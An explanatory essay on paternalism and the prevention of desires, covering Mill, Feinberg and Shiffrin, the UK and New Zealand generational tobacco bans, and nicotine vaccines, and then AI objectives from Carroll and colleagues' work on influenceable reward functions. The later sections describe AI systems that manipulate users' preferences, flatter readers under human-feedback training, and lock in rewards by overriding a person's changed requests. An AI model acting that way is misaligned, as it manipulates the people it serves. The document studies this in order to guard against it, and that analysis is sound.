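The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism, the view that we may step in when someone is not acting fully voluntarily. We may inform them or point out a mistake, but we must then respect whatever they voluntarily choose. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and we can't warn him because we don't speak his language. We may hold him back until we find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go, while a hard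 paternalist thinks we may sometimes stop him anyway.

A softly paternalistic assistant would pause when Mara asks for a bet, show her the odds, ask whether she is sure, and then place it. It can't do anything similar with a desire she doesn't have, because there is no decision to check. A defender of the filter could argue instead that betting is addictive, so Mara's later choices would not be voluntary if she took it up. Mill reasoned similarly about people who sell themselves into slavery. Stopping them restricts their freedom now but preserves more of it later. This is a good argument for keeping people from wanting heroin, but a poor one for keeping Mara from wanting to place small bets on Saturdays.

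Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects the means people choose, from strong paternalism, which opposes their ends. Making a motorcyclist wear a helmet is weak paternalism if she prefers safety to convenience, and strong if she prefers the wind in her hair to safety. The filter is neither, since Mara has made no mistake about means and has no end for it to oppose. People who accept only weak paternalism might still object to the filter, because they usually want people to choose their own ends, and the filter does not leave that choice to Mara.

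### Taking over someone's judgement

In 2000, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin proposed an account of paternalism that doesn't depend on what the other person wants. On her view, paternalists substitute their own judgement for someone else's on a matter that is properly the other person's to decide. By this account, the assistant acted paternalistically even though Mara has no wish to bet, because whether betting is worth her time and money was hers to decide, and the assistant decided it before she could consider it.

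Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, develops this idea with the example of a recovered alcoholic who wants to keep her adult son from drinking. She could keep him ignorant of alcohol's appeal by eating with him only at restaurants that don't serve it, changing the channel when advertisements for it come on, and meddling in his friendships so that none of his friends drink. She could let him consider drinking but exaggerate its dangers. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she could hide from him that a hard-drinking friend has phoned to invite him out.

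The first deception interferes with his ability to recognise an option as worth considering, the second with his ability to choose between options, and the third with his ability to carry out his choice. Cholbi thinks that keeping him ignorant is the most paternalistic and hiding the invitation the least, so keeping him ignorant would need to do him more good to be justified. One reason is that whoever controls which options he notices also determines what he has to choose between and, in the end, what he does. Another is that keeping him ignorant shows the deepest mistrust, because it treats him as unfit even to think about alcohol. In an example much like Mara's filter, Cholbi finds it worse to make someone more frugal by disabling the pop-up advertisements that feed their compulsive spending than by insisting that they not buy you a birthday present.

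The mother who hides the invitation is helping her son stick to his decision not to drink. She isn't overriding anything, so her case doesn't show that preventing a desire is more paternalistic than overriding one. Cholbi mentions a case of overriding, in which somebody ties a woman to a chair so that she can't eat a dessert. He also classes this as interfering only with her ability to carry out a choice, though he adds that it may be worse overall than lying to her about how good the dessert is. But one of his main reasons for treating such interference as mild is that the mother shares her son's aim, and the person who ties up the woman doesn't share hers. When the assistant refuses a bet, it likewise rejects a judgement that Mara has actually made, which some people would find more insulting than never having had the chance to make one.

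It also matters whether the assistant is guarding against the bookmakers or against Mara's own judgement. If it blocks advertisements that exploit lonely people late at night, it may be protecting her judgement from the bookmakers. If it also hides that there is a racecourse nearby, it must be assuming that she would decide badly even with accurate information. Shiffrin's account gives a strong reason to object to hiding the racecourse and a much weaker one to object to blocking the advertisements.

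### Children and the open future

Mill thought that people who interfere with a sane adult for her own good have to justify it, whereas with a child the burden falls on those who object. Shiffrin does not count treating children as children as paternalism. But parents can still be wrong to prevent a desire in their children, and it is hard to say when they are, because every upbringing prevents some desires and so there is no obvious baseline. Parents who take their daughter to church every Sunday and keep no television in the house prevent many desires, and parents who do the opposite prevent others.

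In 1980 Feinberg proposed that children have a right to an open future. On his view, parents must protect rights that are useful only to adults, such as the right to choose a religion or an occupation, until the child grows up. Parents violate such a right in advance if they close off the choice before the child is old enough to make it. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) discusses the test case *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, in which an American court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Bandman sees the ruling as denying a fifteen-year-old, Barbara, the right to decide about her own education.

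Leaving school early makes a girl less likely to want to become a chemist, and leaves her unqualified if she ever does want to. The second effect clearly conflicts with the right to an open future. It is less clear that the first does, because an option can remain open to someone who has no interest in it. For example, a child whose family never mentions the violin can still take lessons at twenty.

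Feinberg thought parents should be guided by the child's natural tendencies and strengthen them. This gives some baseline, but a child's inclinations depend partly on what her parents have already done, and few children are born inclined towards anything as specific as chemistry. Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, argues that children have no distinctive right to an open future, and that their interests or other, uncontroversial rights are enough to support any justified claims made in its name. If Millum is right, we should ask how having or lacking a desire would affect a particular child. That question is much harder to answer about a religion than about cigarettes.

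### Banning cigarettes for everyone or for one generation

The UK has about 6.0 million smokers, and smoking kills around 80,000 people there each year, according to the government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill Impact assessment* (2024). A ban on selling cigarettes would override the desires of everyone who wanted to keep smoking. Some would be grateful, because they wish they didn't want to smoke. Others know the risks and smoke anyway, and only a hard paternalist could defend stopping them for their own good. A tax is milder, and Arneson (2005) suggests in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that a government could tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking and still call itself liberal.

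Parliament chose to ban tobacco sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. The government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026) reports that the bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2027 it will be an offence to sell tobacco to people in this group, or for an adult to buy it on their behalf.

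The oldest people in this group turn 18 on the day the ban begins. Shops already can't legally sell tobacco to anyone under 18, so nobody who can legally buy cigarettes now will lose that right. The NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024) confirms that older smokers can keep buying cigarettes and that all adults can still buy vapes. The ban is what Dworkin calls impure paternalism, because it restricts shopkeepers in order to protect their customers.

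Unlike Mara's filter, the ban is public, and so is its aim of changing what people want. Matthes and Berrick (2026) point out in *Reshaping the social meaning of smoking* that an ordinary age limit presents smoking as something people grow into. The new law removes the suggestion that smoking becomes acceptable at some age. Teenagers who dislike the law can say so, and later vote for a party that would repeal it.

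New Zealand's parliament passed a generational tobacco ban in December 2022, along with plans to cut the number of tobacco shops by 95% and remove nearly all the nicotine from cigarettes. A new coalition government repealed all three measures on 28 February 2024 (Ait Ouakrim, Howe and colleagues, 2024, *Who pays the price for New Zealand's tobacco backflip?*). Since 1 November 2025, the Maldives has banned everyone born on or after 1 January 2007 from buying or using tobacco.

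### What the models predict

*Historic smokefree generation law will protect 4 million young people*, by the British anti-smoking charity ASH, summarises the UK government's modelling. In that modelling, smoking among people aged 14 to 30 falls from 11.2% in 2023 to practically zero by 2050, and the ban prevents 154,800 deaths by 2100. Smoking was likely to decline anyway, and Bauld's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill* compares forecasts with and without the ban for everyone aged 14 and over. Smoking falls from 12.4% in 2023 to 4.9% in 2100 without the ban, but to 1.5% in 2056 and practically zero by 2100 with it.

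These forecasts depend heavily on how many people the ban deters from starting, which nobody has yet observed across a whole country. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the evidence behind British laws, at first found that the government had not adequately supported some key assumptions. It approved a revised assessment in April 2024, according to its *Tobacco and Vapes Bill* (2024).

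The New Zealand package includes both a generational ban and measures that affect people who already smoke, so their effects can be compared. In *Tobacco endgame intervention impacts on health gains and Māori:non-Māori health inequity*, Ait Ouakrim, Wilson and colleagues (2023) modelled the measures separately and together, and estimated that the whole package would give the population 594,000 extra years of healthy life.

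| Measure by itself | Share of the package's health gain | Effect on desires |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no nicotine in cigarettes | 97% | Overrides smokers' wish for ordinary cigarettes and may remove the craving; keeps new smokers from becoming addicted |
| 95% fewer shops | 19% | Makes the wish to smoke harder to satisfy |
| No sales to people born after 2005 | 12% | Prevents some people from wanting to smoke; overrides the wish in others |

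The shares add up to more than 100% because the measures overlap. A smoker who would quit if nicotine were removed, and would also quit if the shop closed, is counted under both.

On these figures, a government that leaves current smokers alone gives up most of the possible benefit. But the model is unfavourable to the generational ban in two ways. It covers only people who were alive in 2020, although the ban would also apply to everyone born later. It also discounts future health by 3% a year, which reduces the ban's estimated benefit because most of the harm from smoking comes decades after the first cigarette. A healthy year gained fifty years from now counts for less than a quarter of one gained today. The 97% figure is also uncertain because it relies on experts' estimates of how many smokers would quit or switch to vaping.

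Consent was a problem for the package as a whole. Smoking is much more common among Māori than among other New Zealanders, so Māori stood to gain the most. But the researchers warned that if a mostly non-Indigenous government imposed measures on Māori, this would conflict with Māori aspirations to self-determination. In the mid-2000s, Māori leaders had themselves proposed an end to tobacco, and the government set up a Māori group to help oversee the plan. This partly answers the charge that officials substituted their judgement for other people's, though a group's leaders can't consent for each of its members.

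### People who want to smoke anyway

The UK ban will not keep everyone in the new generation from wanting to smoke. About 83% of smokers start in their teens, according to the NHS, many of them presumably before they can legally buy cigarettes. Some of those who turn 18 in 2027 will already smoke. When a shop refuses to sell them cigarettes, the ban overrides their desire, and it will keep doing so for the rest of their lives.

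How many people this affects depends on how well the ban works. *Annex 1* describes the government's earlier modelling, which used several possible reductions in the number of people below the age of sale who start smoking each year, including 30%, 60% and 90%. Suppose that 1,000 of them would otherwise start in a particular year. A 90% reduction would keep 900 from starting and leave 100 wanting cigarettes that no shop may sell them. A 30% reduction would keep 300 from starting and leave 700 in that position. The same law could therefore mostly prevent the desire to smoke or mostly override it.

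We can't separate the two effects by making an exception for the 100. If shops served them, some of the other 900 would probably start smoking too, since the difficulty of getting cigarettes helps deter them. The 100 therefore go without partly for other people's sake. This makes the ban less purely paternalistic towards them, but it also gives them a complaint that current smokers don't have, which is that somebody born a day before the cut-off can legally buy the same packet.

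New Zealand's prime minister, Christopher Luxon, similarly objected that it made little sense to let a 36-year-old smoke but not a 35-year-old. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC) replied that the full package would have reduced smoking to about 0.004%, so shops would rarely have had to tell the two apart. This reply is less useful in the UK, where the law does not remove the nicotine from cigarettes. It also answers only the practical side of the objection, since unequal treatment doesn't become fair just because few people want what the law denies them.

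Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, offers a way to justify refusing the 100 without calling them irrational. He discusses a young woman who gladly sacrifices her old age for small gains now, and who will reject that outlook when she is old. A person usually knows best what she values now, but she has no special insight into what she will value in forty years, and other people may have seen many like her change their minds. If we let her do as she likes now, she may be unable to live by her own values later. Davies concludes that we may sometimes restrict her for the sake of her later outlook, and that a serious risk of such a change can be enough to justify this if the harm would be great.

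This fits many smokers, who come to wish they had never started, but not a woman who smokes contentedly until she dies at seventy. Nobody can tell when a smoker is twenty which kind she will be. Davies also considers waiting to help people until they have changed their minds, which would not be paternalistic, but he argues that helping them then can place a much greater burden on everyone else. With smoking, such help also often comes too late.

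### A vaccine against nicotine

A nicotine vaccine would make the body produce antibodies that bind to nicotine in the blood, so little of it reaches the brain. Hasman and Holm (2004), in *Nicotine conjugate vaccine*, asked whether giving such a vaccine to children would violate a "right to a smoking future". The question is still hypothetical. SCI's *Butt out* reports that one vaccine failed in trials in 2009 and another in 2011, though patients who quit tended to have more antibodies.

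A girl vaccinated against nicotine could still buy and smoke a cigarette out of curiosity, but she would feel little and so be much less likely to want another. If she wanted the effect of nicotine as an adult, she couldn't get it from a cigarette or a vape. The vaccine would therefore prevent most cravings but frustrate anyone who came to want that effect anyway. She could escape a sales ban by moving abroad or waiting for a repeal, but neither would undo the vaccination.

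McMahon-Parkes reports that Hasman and Holm opposed giving infants and young children a permanently effective nicotine vaccine because it would take away their right to a smoking future. She disagrees, citing the private and public benefits of preventing addiction. Justice Everywhere's *Nicotine Vaccines and Childrens' Rights to an Open Future* adds that doctors could give the vaccine alongside those for polio and measles, so it need not cause parents extra trouble.

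The right to an open future gives Hasman and Holm less support than it seems to. In *Vaccination and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Feldman (2021) uses the same right to argue that children may be entitled to vaccination against disease, and they may similarly be entitled to protection from addiction. A forty-year-old who has tried six times to stop smoking does not have a more open future than one who never enjoyed it. Feinberg's right is most convincing when it protects choices that shape a whole life, such as religion or career, which matter more than the pleasure of nicotine.

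Hasman and Holm's objection to permanence is stronger. A vaccine that wore off at eighteen would protect children through the years when most smokers start, and would leave adults free to find out whether they liked nicotine and to decide whether to have another dose. Wolters, de Wert and colleagues (2016), in *Lifestyle Vaccines and Public Health*, discuss whether governments should pay for research into such vaccines. Giving one to an adult who asks for it to help her quit is not paternalistic, even if it permanently removes a pleasure, because she has chosen to lose it.

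If the state will refuse this generation cigarettes anyway, a permanent vaccine would spare people some frustration, as the filter did when the assistant was going to refuse Mara's bets. Yet many people who accept the sales ban would be more disturbed if the state also vaccinated children so they wouldn't mind it. Shiffrin's account helps explain why. A teenager who is refused cigarettes can still decide that the law is wrong and that smoking would be worth the risk, but one who can't feel nicotine's effect has no way to judge what she is missing.

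## How an AI system's objective treats preferences it could create or prevent

When developers choose an AI system's objective, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, they decide whether to count preferences that people might come to hold. A parliament that bans cigarettes for one generation makes a similar decision about the wishes of people who might have enjoyed smoking. The system doesn't score higher for protecting a preference that adds nothing to its score, but it can score higher by keeping a preference from forming if that preference would lower its score.

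*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse if she ever requests unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, while obeying would go against what she asked for earlier. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might instead learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than reminding her to eat well, and so remove the wish that made her ask for help.

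### A model in which preferences change

Researchers usually describe such a system with a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function scores the step. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what the person wants, and it never changes.

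Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of outlooks the person could have, and each outlook θ has its own reward function, R_θ. T gives the probability of each next state and outlook, given the current state, outlook and action. The assistant's action today therefore affects both what happens to Mara and how she will judge it.

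An outlook in this model includes more than preferences. R_θ is what the best available method of learning preferences would produce if applied to the person at that moment, so it also reflects moods, hunger and mistaken beliefs. For example, if the method can't distinguish being full from a change in taste, a man who has just eaten breakfast appears to have stopped liking breakfast.

Each reward function can score any step, including steps at which the person has a different outlook. The model can therefore represent someone's horror today at a future in which they would be content, but it doesn't determine which outlook's score to use. If one policy is best by every outlook the person could reach, we can choose it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which outlooks count.

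We could treat Mara's outlook as one more fact about the world and use a single reward function that depends on it. The obvious such function scores each step by the outlook she has at that step. Choosing that function still means deciding which outlooks count, and this choice is risky.

### Influence compared with inaction

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare a policy with one that always does nothing, which they write as π_noop, for "no operation". The natural reward evolution is the set of paths a person's outlook might take under that policy, with the probability of each. If ξ stands for a path of outlooks, a policy π influences the person whenever

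P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop)

Suppose that Mara, left alone, has a 40% chance of coming to want to bet within a year. A filter that cuts the chance to zero influences her, even though her outlook never visibly changes. An advertising campaign that raises it to 80% also influences her. Talking her out of a wish to bet counts as influence if she would otherwise have kept it. A refusal doesn't count if she goes on wanting to bet as she would have anyway. The definition therefore covers preventing, removing and creating a preference, but not overriding one.

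The definition also does not require intent. If developers reward a system only for behaving as randomly as possible, and its random behaviour happens to change people, the system still counts as influencing them. The objective even gives an "incentive" for influence, which here means only that every best policy influences people.

As with Mara's feed, it can be hard to say what counts as inaction. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender chooses between showing news and clickbait. They count showing news as inaction because a feed ranked by users' votes would show it by default, but they call that decision somewhat arbitrary.

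### Scoring each moment by the person's outlook at the time

The main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. As his ordinary self, Bob gives a score of 10 to the system doing nothing and −100 to it showing him conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to the system doing nothing and 100 to it showing him more.

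Write R(θ, t) for the score that outlook θ gives to step t, and θₜ for the outlook Bob actually has at that step. Real-time reward adds up the scores he gives as he goes along:

Real-time reward = Σ R(θₜ, t)

| Length of the plan | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 steps | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

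Over H steps, doing nothing yields 10H and converting Bob yields 100H − 200, so converting him yields more if H is at least 3. The loss occurs once and falls on Bob as he was before the conversion, while all the later gains come from Bob as he is afterwards.

Real-time reward resembles the proactive view of well-being, since it counts the satisfaction of new preferences whether or not the system created them. Recommenders trained to collect as many clicks as possible over time roughly maximise real-time reward, according to Carroll and colleagues, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

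The objective can even favor an action that a person would reject under every outlook he might have. In another of the paper's examples, a man's ordinary self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while his influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather the system did nothing. But over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing him for nine steps and doing nothing on the tenth earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system changes him because his influenced self scores both options higher.

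Summing Bob's real-time rewards is meaningful only if the ordinary Bob and the converted Bob use a common scale, and Paul doubted that Pettigrew's averages had one. Someone could defend real-time reward by saying that Bob's scores must be wrong, because he would have scored the first step at −10,000 if he really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to match, and the ordinary Bob could respond in turn, without end.

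### Scoring by the last outlook or the first

Final reward uses only the outlook the person ends up with, θ_H:

Final reward = Σ R(θ_H, t)

Scoring every step by a person's final preferences sounds reasonable if people grow wiser, but it also rewards an AI system for changing those preferences. Over three steps, converting Bob now scores 300, while leaving him alone scores 30. Converting him scores higher even in a one-step plan, because Bob judges that step by his new preferences and gives it 100. The system also has a reason to prevent any preference that would lead someone to give low scores at the end.

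Carroll and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people choose between answers after reading them. A chatbot can do well by giving a better answer, or by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. The comparison relies on a simplified account of how developers train chatbots, but it helps explain why chatbots so often tell people what they like to hear.

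Initial reward uses the outlook the person starts with, θ₀:

Initial reward = Σ R(θ₀, t)

Now the system leaves Bob alone, since his ordinary self scores three steps of conspiracy theories at −300. But if he was already a convert when the system started, the same formula gives 300 for showing him more and −300 for stopping. He would lose interest after one step if left alone, so the system has to keep him from changing his mind. If he did return to his ordinary self and asked for something else, the system would override that request and convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

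In a less fanciful version, developers teach a therapy chatbot Charlie's preferences at the outset, when he endorses some unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot then encourages those habits, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because by then he may simply repeat what the chatbot has encouraged.

In the cooking game Overcooked, one system prevents a person from forming a taste and another creates that taste, even though the person starts with the same preference in both cases. The person and a robot make soup together, and each soup needs three onions and one plate. The person gets a little enjoyment from the tasks themselves, worth θ points for delivering an onion and 1 − θ for a plate, where θ lies between 0 and 1. People grow to like what they do, so each onion they deliver moves θ halfway towards 1 and each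 plate halves it. θ starts at 0, so at first the person enjoys delivering only plates.

A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to stop the person from ever putting an onion in the pot. One onion would raise θ to 0.5, and the person might then spend more time on onions, which their starting self doesn't enjoy. So the robot blocks the onion even when delivering it would help with the soup. A robot that maximises real-time or final reward instead blocks the plates until the person gives in and starts on the onions, because someone who loves onions can get up to 3 points of enjoyment per soup, compared with 1 for someone who loves plates.

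A system that judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI system could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. By his initial preferences, a life of poetry is best, so the system makes him a poet and keeps him one for as long as it runs, even though he now scores every step at −10. The system therefore creates an aversion and then overrides it.

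### Scoring by the outlook the person would have had

Natural-shift reward tries to avoid lock-in without counting preferences that the system created. It scores each step by the outlooks the person might have had if the system had done nothing, weighted by their probabilities:

Natural-shift reward = Σ over t, Σ over θ, P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) × R(θ, t)

If Bob starts as a convert, the system shows him conspiracy theories once more and then stops, because by the second step he would naturally have lost interest. He still wants them at that point, but only because the system kept him interested, so his wish doesn't count.

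This objective also counts preferences that the system prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mara would have a 40% chance of wanting to bet during a month one year from now if nobody filtered her feed. If she wants to bet, she scores an unfiltered month at 10 and a filtered one at 0. If she doesn't, she finds the advertisements a nuisance and scores an unfiltered month at 2 and a filtered one at 6.

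An unfiltered month scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 on both real-time and natural-shift reward. With the filter, Mara never wants to bet, so real-time reward counts only her uninterested preferences, and the filter scores 6. It scores higher than the unfiltered month because the preference that would have counted against it never forms. Natural-shift reward still gives 40% of the weight to the gambler she might have become, so the filter scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, below the unfiltered month. The filter would score higher on natural-shift reward too if her chance of wanting to bet were below about 29%.

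The rule has a drawback, as Derek's case shows. Left alone, he would have stayed an ambitious man who never wrote, so natural-shift reward counts the ambition and leaves out the misery of the poet he becomes. Mara's desire for an accordion after her hypnosis raised the same problem. A desire or an aversion can matter to someone once they have it, even if they should never have been given it. Natural-shift reward also uses the path a person would have taken alone as the standard, so it cannot value an improvement on that path.

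### Short and long horizons

If a system converts Bob only when it plans at least three steps ahead, developers might limit it to considering the present step. Under myopic reward, the system maximises R(θₜ, t) separately at each step. It doesn't convert the ordinary Bob, but if he is already a convert, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories.

Some influence, however, earns the system an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned later, so a myopic recommender chooses it, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

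Planning further ahead has its own danger, which they prove for a simple class of cases. Suppose a person has only two possible outlooks, the change from one to the other is irreversible, and every action has a predictable result. If the average real-time reward per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then over a long enough horizon every best policy causes the change. This is because the reward lost in making the change is fixed, while the gain recurs at each step. A gain of 1 per step makes up for a loss of 1,000 after 1,000 steps.

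A longer horizon also lets a system find kinds of influence that take many steps, such as building a habit. Developers who lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait may therefore end up with a recommender that encourages addiction. These arguments don't establish whether that happens in practice.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. A recommender that always picks the one video it predicts will lead to the longest session can end up acting as if it planned ahead, even though it never plans a sequence. This can happen if engineers keep retraining it on the sessions its own choices produced, because its predictions come to account for what it will recommend next. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, this process leads to the same policy as planning for long sessions from the start. The match is looser on real platforms, because they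 filter and reshuffle their recommendations and their users change.

### Ruling out influence or giving every outlook a veto

Constrained real-time reward maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged. This rules out both creating and preventing preferences, but still lets the assistant refuse a bet if the refusal doesn't affect what Mara wants. It is also very restrictive. A tutor who left a pupil's interests exactly as they would have been anyway would be of little use.

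With privileged reward, designers pick one outlook and score everything by it. For Bob, they would presumably pick the outlook of his ordinary self. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch when her AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want the nudge. Once energised, she wants to be nudged even at times when she is tired. The numbers are the same as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. If the right answer is to protect the ordinary Bob but side with the energised Diana, no formula that uses only those numbers can get both cases right.

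The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, requires influence to be "unambiguously desirable". Let EU(θ, π) be the total score that outlook θ expects to give policy π. A policy passes only if

EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that can't be improved for any outlook without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher would all prefer either career to staying undecided, so the system may encourage one of the two.

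Every outlook that a policy could produce gets a veto, whether or not the person ever has it. If doing nothing means leaving Mara's feed unfiltered, the keen gambler she might become can block the filter, even if she has only a 1% chance of becoming one. The Mara who dislikes betting can likewise block a campaign to turn her into a gambler. With so many vetoes, doing nothing is often the only policy left, as it is for Bob, Derek and Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and add that if no action passes, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran think a standard that recommends inaction so often makes alignment trivial.

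The verdicts on Bob and Derek below come from Carroll and colleagues. Those on Mara follow from the invented numbers above.

| Objective | Bob, at first an ordinary sceptic | Derek, who wants to be a poet | Mara, who doesn't yet want to bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | Filter |
| Final | Convert him | Push him, then stop at the last step | Filter |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Push him | Filter |
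| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Push him | No filter |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Push him | Filter |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | No filter |
| Privileged | Depends on the outlook chosen | Depends on the outlook chosen | Depends on the outlook chosen |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | No filter |

Final reward gives an odd result for Derek because he regains his ambition once the pushing stops. The system pushes him to write until the last step and then stops, so he admires poets again when he judges his years as a poet.

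Only the three objectives that depend on what Mara would have wanted without the filter reject it. Initial reward protects Bob, but it doesn't protect a preference that Mara has yet to form. These small examples prove that each objective can go wrong, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows all of a person's possible outlooks and how they change. They think this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the outlooks would still conflict even if the system had perfect knowledge.

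### Penalising refusals

An objective can also encourage prevention by accident. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Mara's assistant can either leave her feed alone or set up a filter. She will ask to bet 20 times over the next year if it leaves the feed alone, and never if it sets up the filter. The developers deduct 3 points for every bet the assistant places, because betting drains her savings, and 1 point for setting up the filter, because that takes some computing. They also deduct 2 points for every request it refuses, because they want it to respect her wishes.

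| What the assistant does | Cost with no penalty for refusing | Cost with a penalty of 2 per refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Places every bet | 20 × 3 = 60 | 60 |
| Refuses every bet | 0 | 20 × 2 = 40 |
| Sets up the filter | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, the assistant leaves Mara's feed alone and openly refuses to place her bets. Any penalty above 0.05 points per refusal is enough to make it filter the feed instead, because 20 refusals then lose more points than filtering does. A larger penalty would not get Mara her bets either. Above 3 points, placing a bet loses fewer points than refusing it, but filtering still loses fewer than both. The developers meant the penalty to protect Mara's right to decide, but it gives the assistant a reason to keep her from wanting to bet in the first place.

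The problem is that the penalty applies only to requests that Mara makes. The developers could also subtract points for influence, say 50 for keeping her from wanting to bet. The assistant would then lose 51 points for filtering and 40 for refusing, so it would go back to refusing. But if Mara had asked for the filter because she watched her father gamble, the assistant would lose those 50 points for doing what she wanted. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent preferences about being influenced, and suggest extending it so that people can score changes in their own outlook.

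To charge for influence at all, developers also need an estimate of what Mara would have come to want without the filter.

### Estimating the missing path in a simulation

Carroll and three co-authors had proposed a way to make such estimates two years earlier, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They tested it only on simulated users, which let them compare the estimates with the users' true preferences.

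The method starts from records of what past recommenders showed people and what those people chose. Nobody can observe the preferences behind the choices, so the researchers assume that the more a user likes an item, the more likely the user is to pick it. They then train a neural network to estimate each user's next preferences from their history, and correct it when those preferences would not have led to the user's actual choice.

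To predict the effects of a new recommender, the researchers let it show a batch of items to the model of the user. The model picks one, and they add that choice to the user's history and repeat the process. Running the whole simulation many times gives a range of paths the user's preferences might take. They can do the same for any other recommender, including one nobody has used.

They also need a standard for judging those paths. They name two "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful and treat large departures from these as suspect, without trying to define good changes. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is how preferences would change with a recommender that picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

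Comparison with the random recommender can reveal a preference that a system prevented. If a user would have come to love jazz under random recommendations, and the new recommender never shows any, its recommendations will score poorly when judged by the tastes the user would have had. Comparison with the user's initial preferences instead rewards a system for keeping those preferences unchanged. The researchers say they don't want a recommender that tries to keep people as they are, which is one reason they combine the measures.

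In the simulation, each user's taste was a point on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. The simulation made users' choices more predictable in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people there. The experiment compared three recommenders: a myopic one, one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time, and a version of the second that was also rewarded for staying close to the safe shifts.

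| Score for the items users chose | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning gathered the users into one region of the circle, and the myopic system did so less. Reinforcement learning did 35% worse on the summed score than the myopic system, which did 40% worse than the penalised one. Reinforcement learning without the penalty got the most engagement, so a company that measured only engagement would have picked the system that changed its users most.

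The result is weak evidence of how common such manipulation is. The experiment used a setting chosen so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change people, and real platforms may differ. The penalised system also had an advantage in the final sum, because its training rewarded the same three scores that were added together. The individual scores are more informative. The penalised system's engagement was less than a third lower than that of unpenalised reinforcement learning, and it stayed much closer to both safe shifts.

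Those figures come from systems trained directly on the simulated users. In practice, developers would have to train and test on the learned model of users, so the researchers tried that too. The penalised system still did much better, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two systems correctly, and its estimate for the penalised system was nearly right, but it estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value.

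### Work since 2025

Kanwal and Tran build on the DR-MDP, keeping the idea that the system affects a person's preferences, and add two distinctions. First, they separate beliefs from preferences, which a DR-MDP combines in θ. This distinguishes an assistant that corrects Mara's mistaken idea of the odds from one that gives her a taste for risk, even if she ends up placing the same bets. Second, they separate what the system does from how it presents things, because designers choose the layout of a feed while the system learns which items to put in it.

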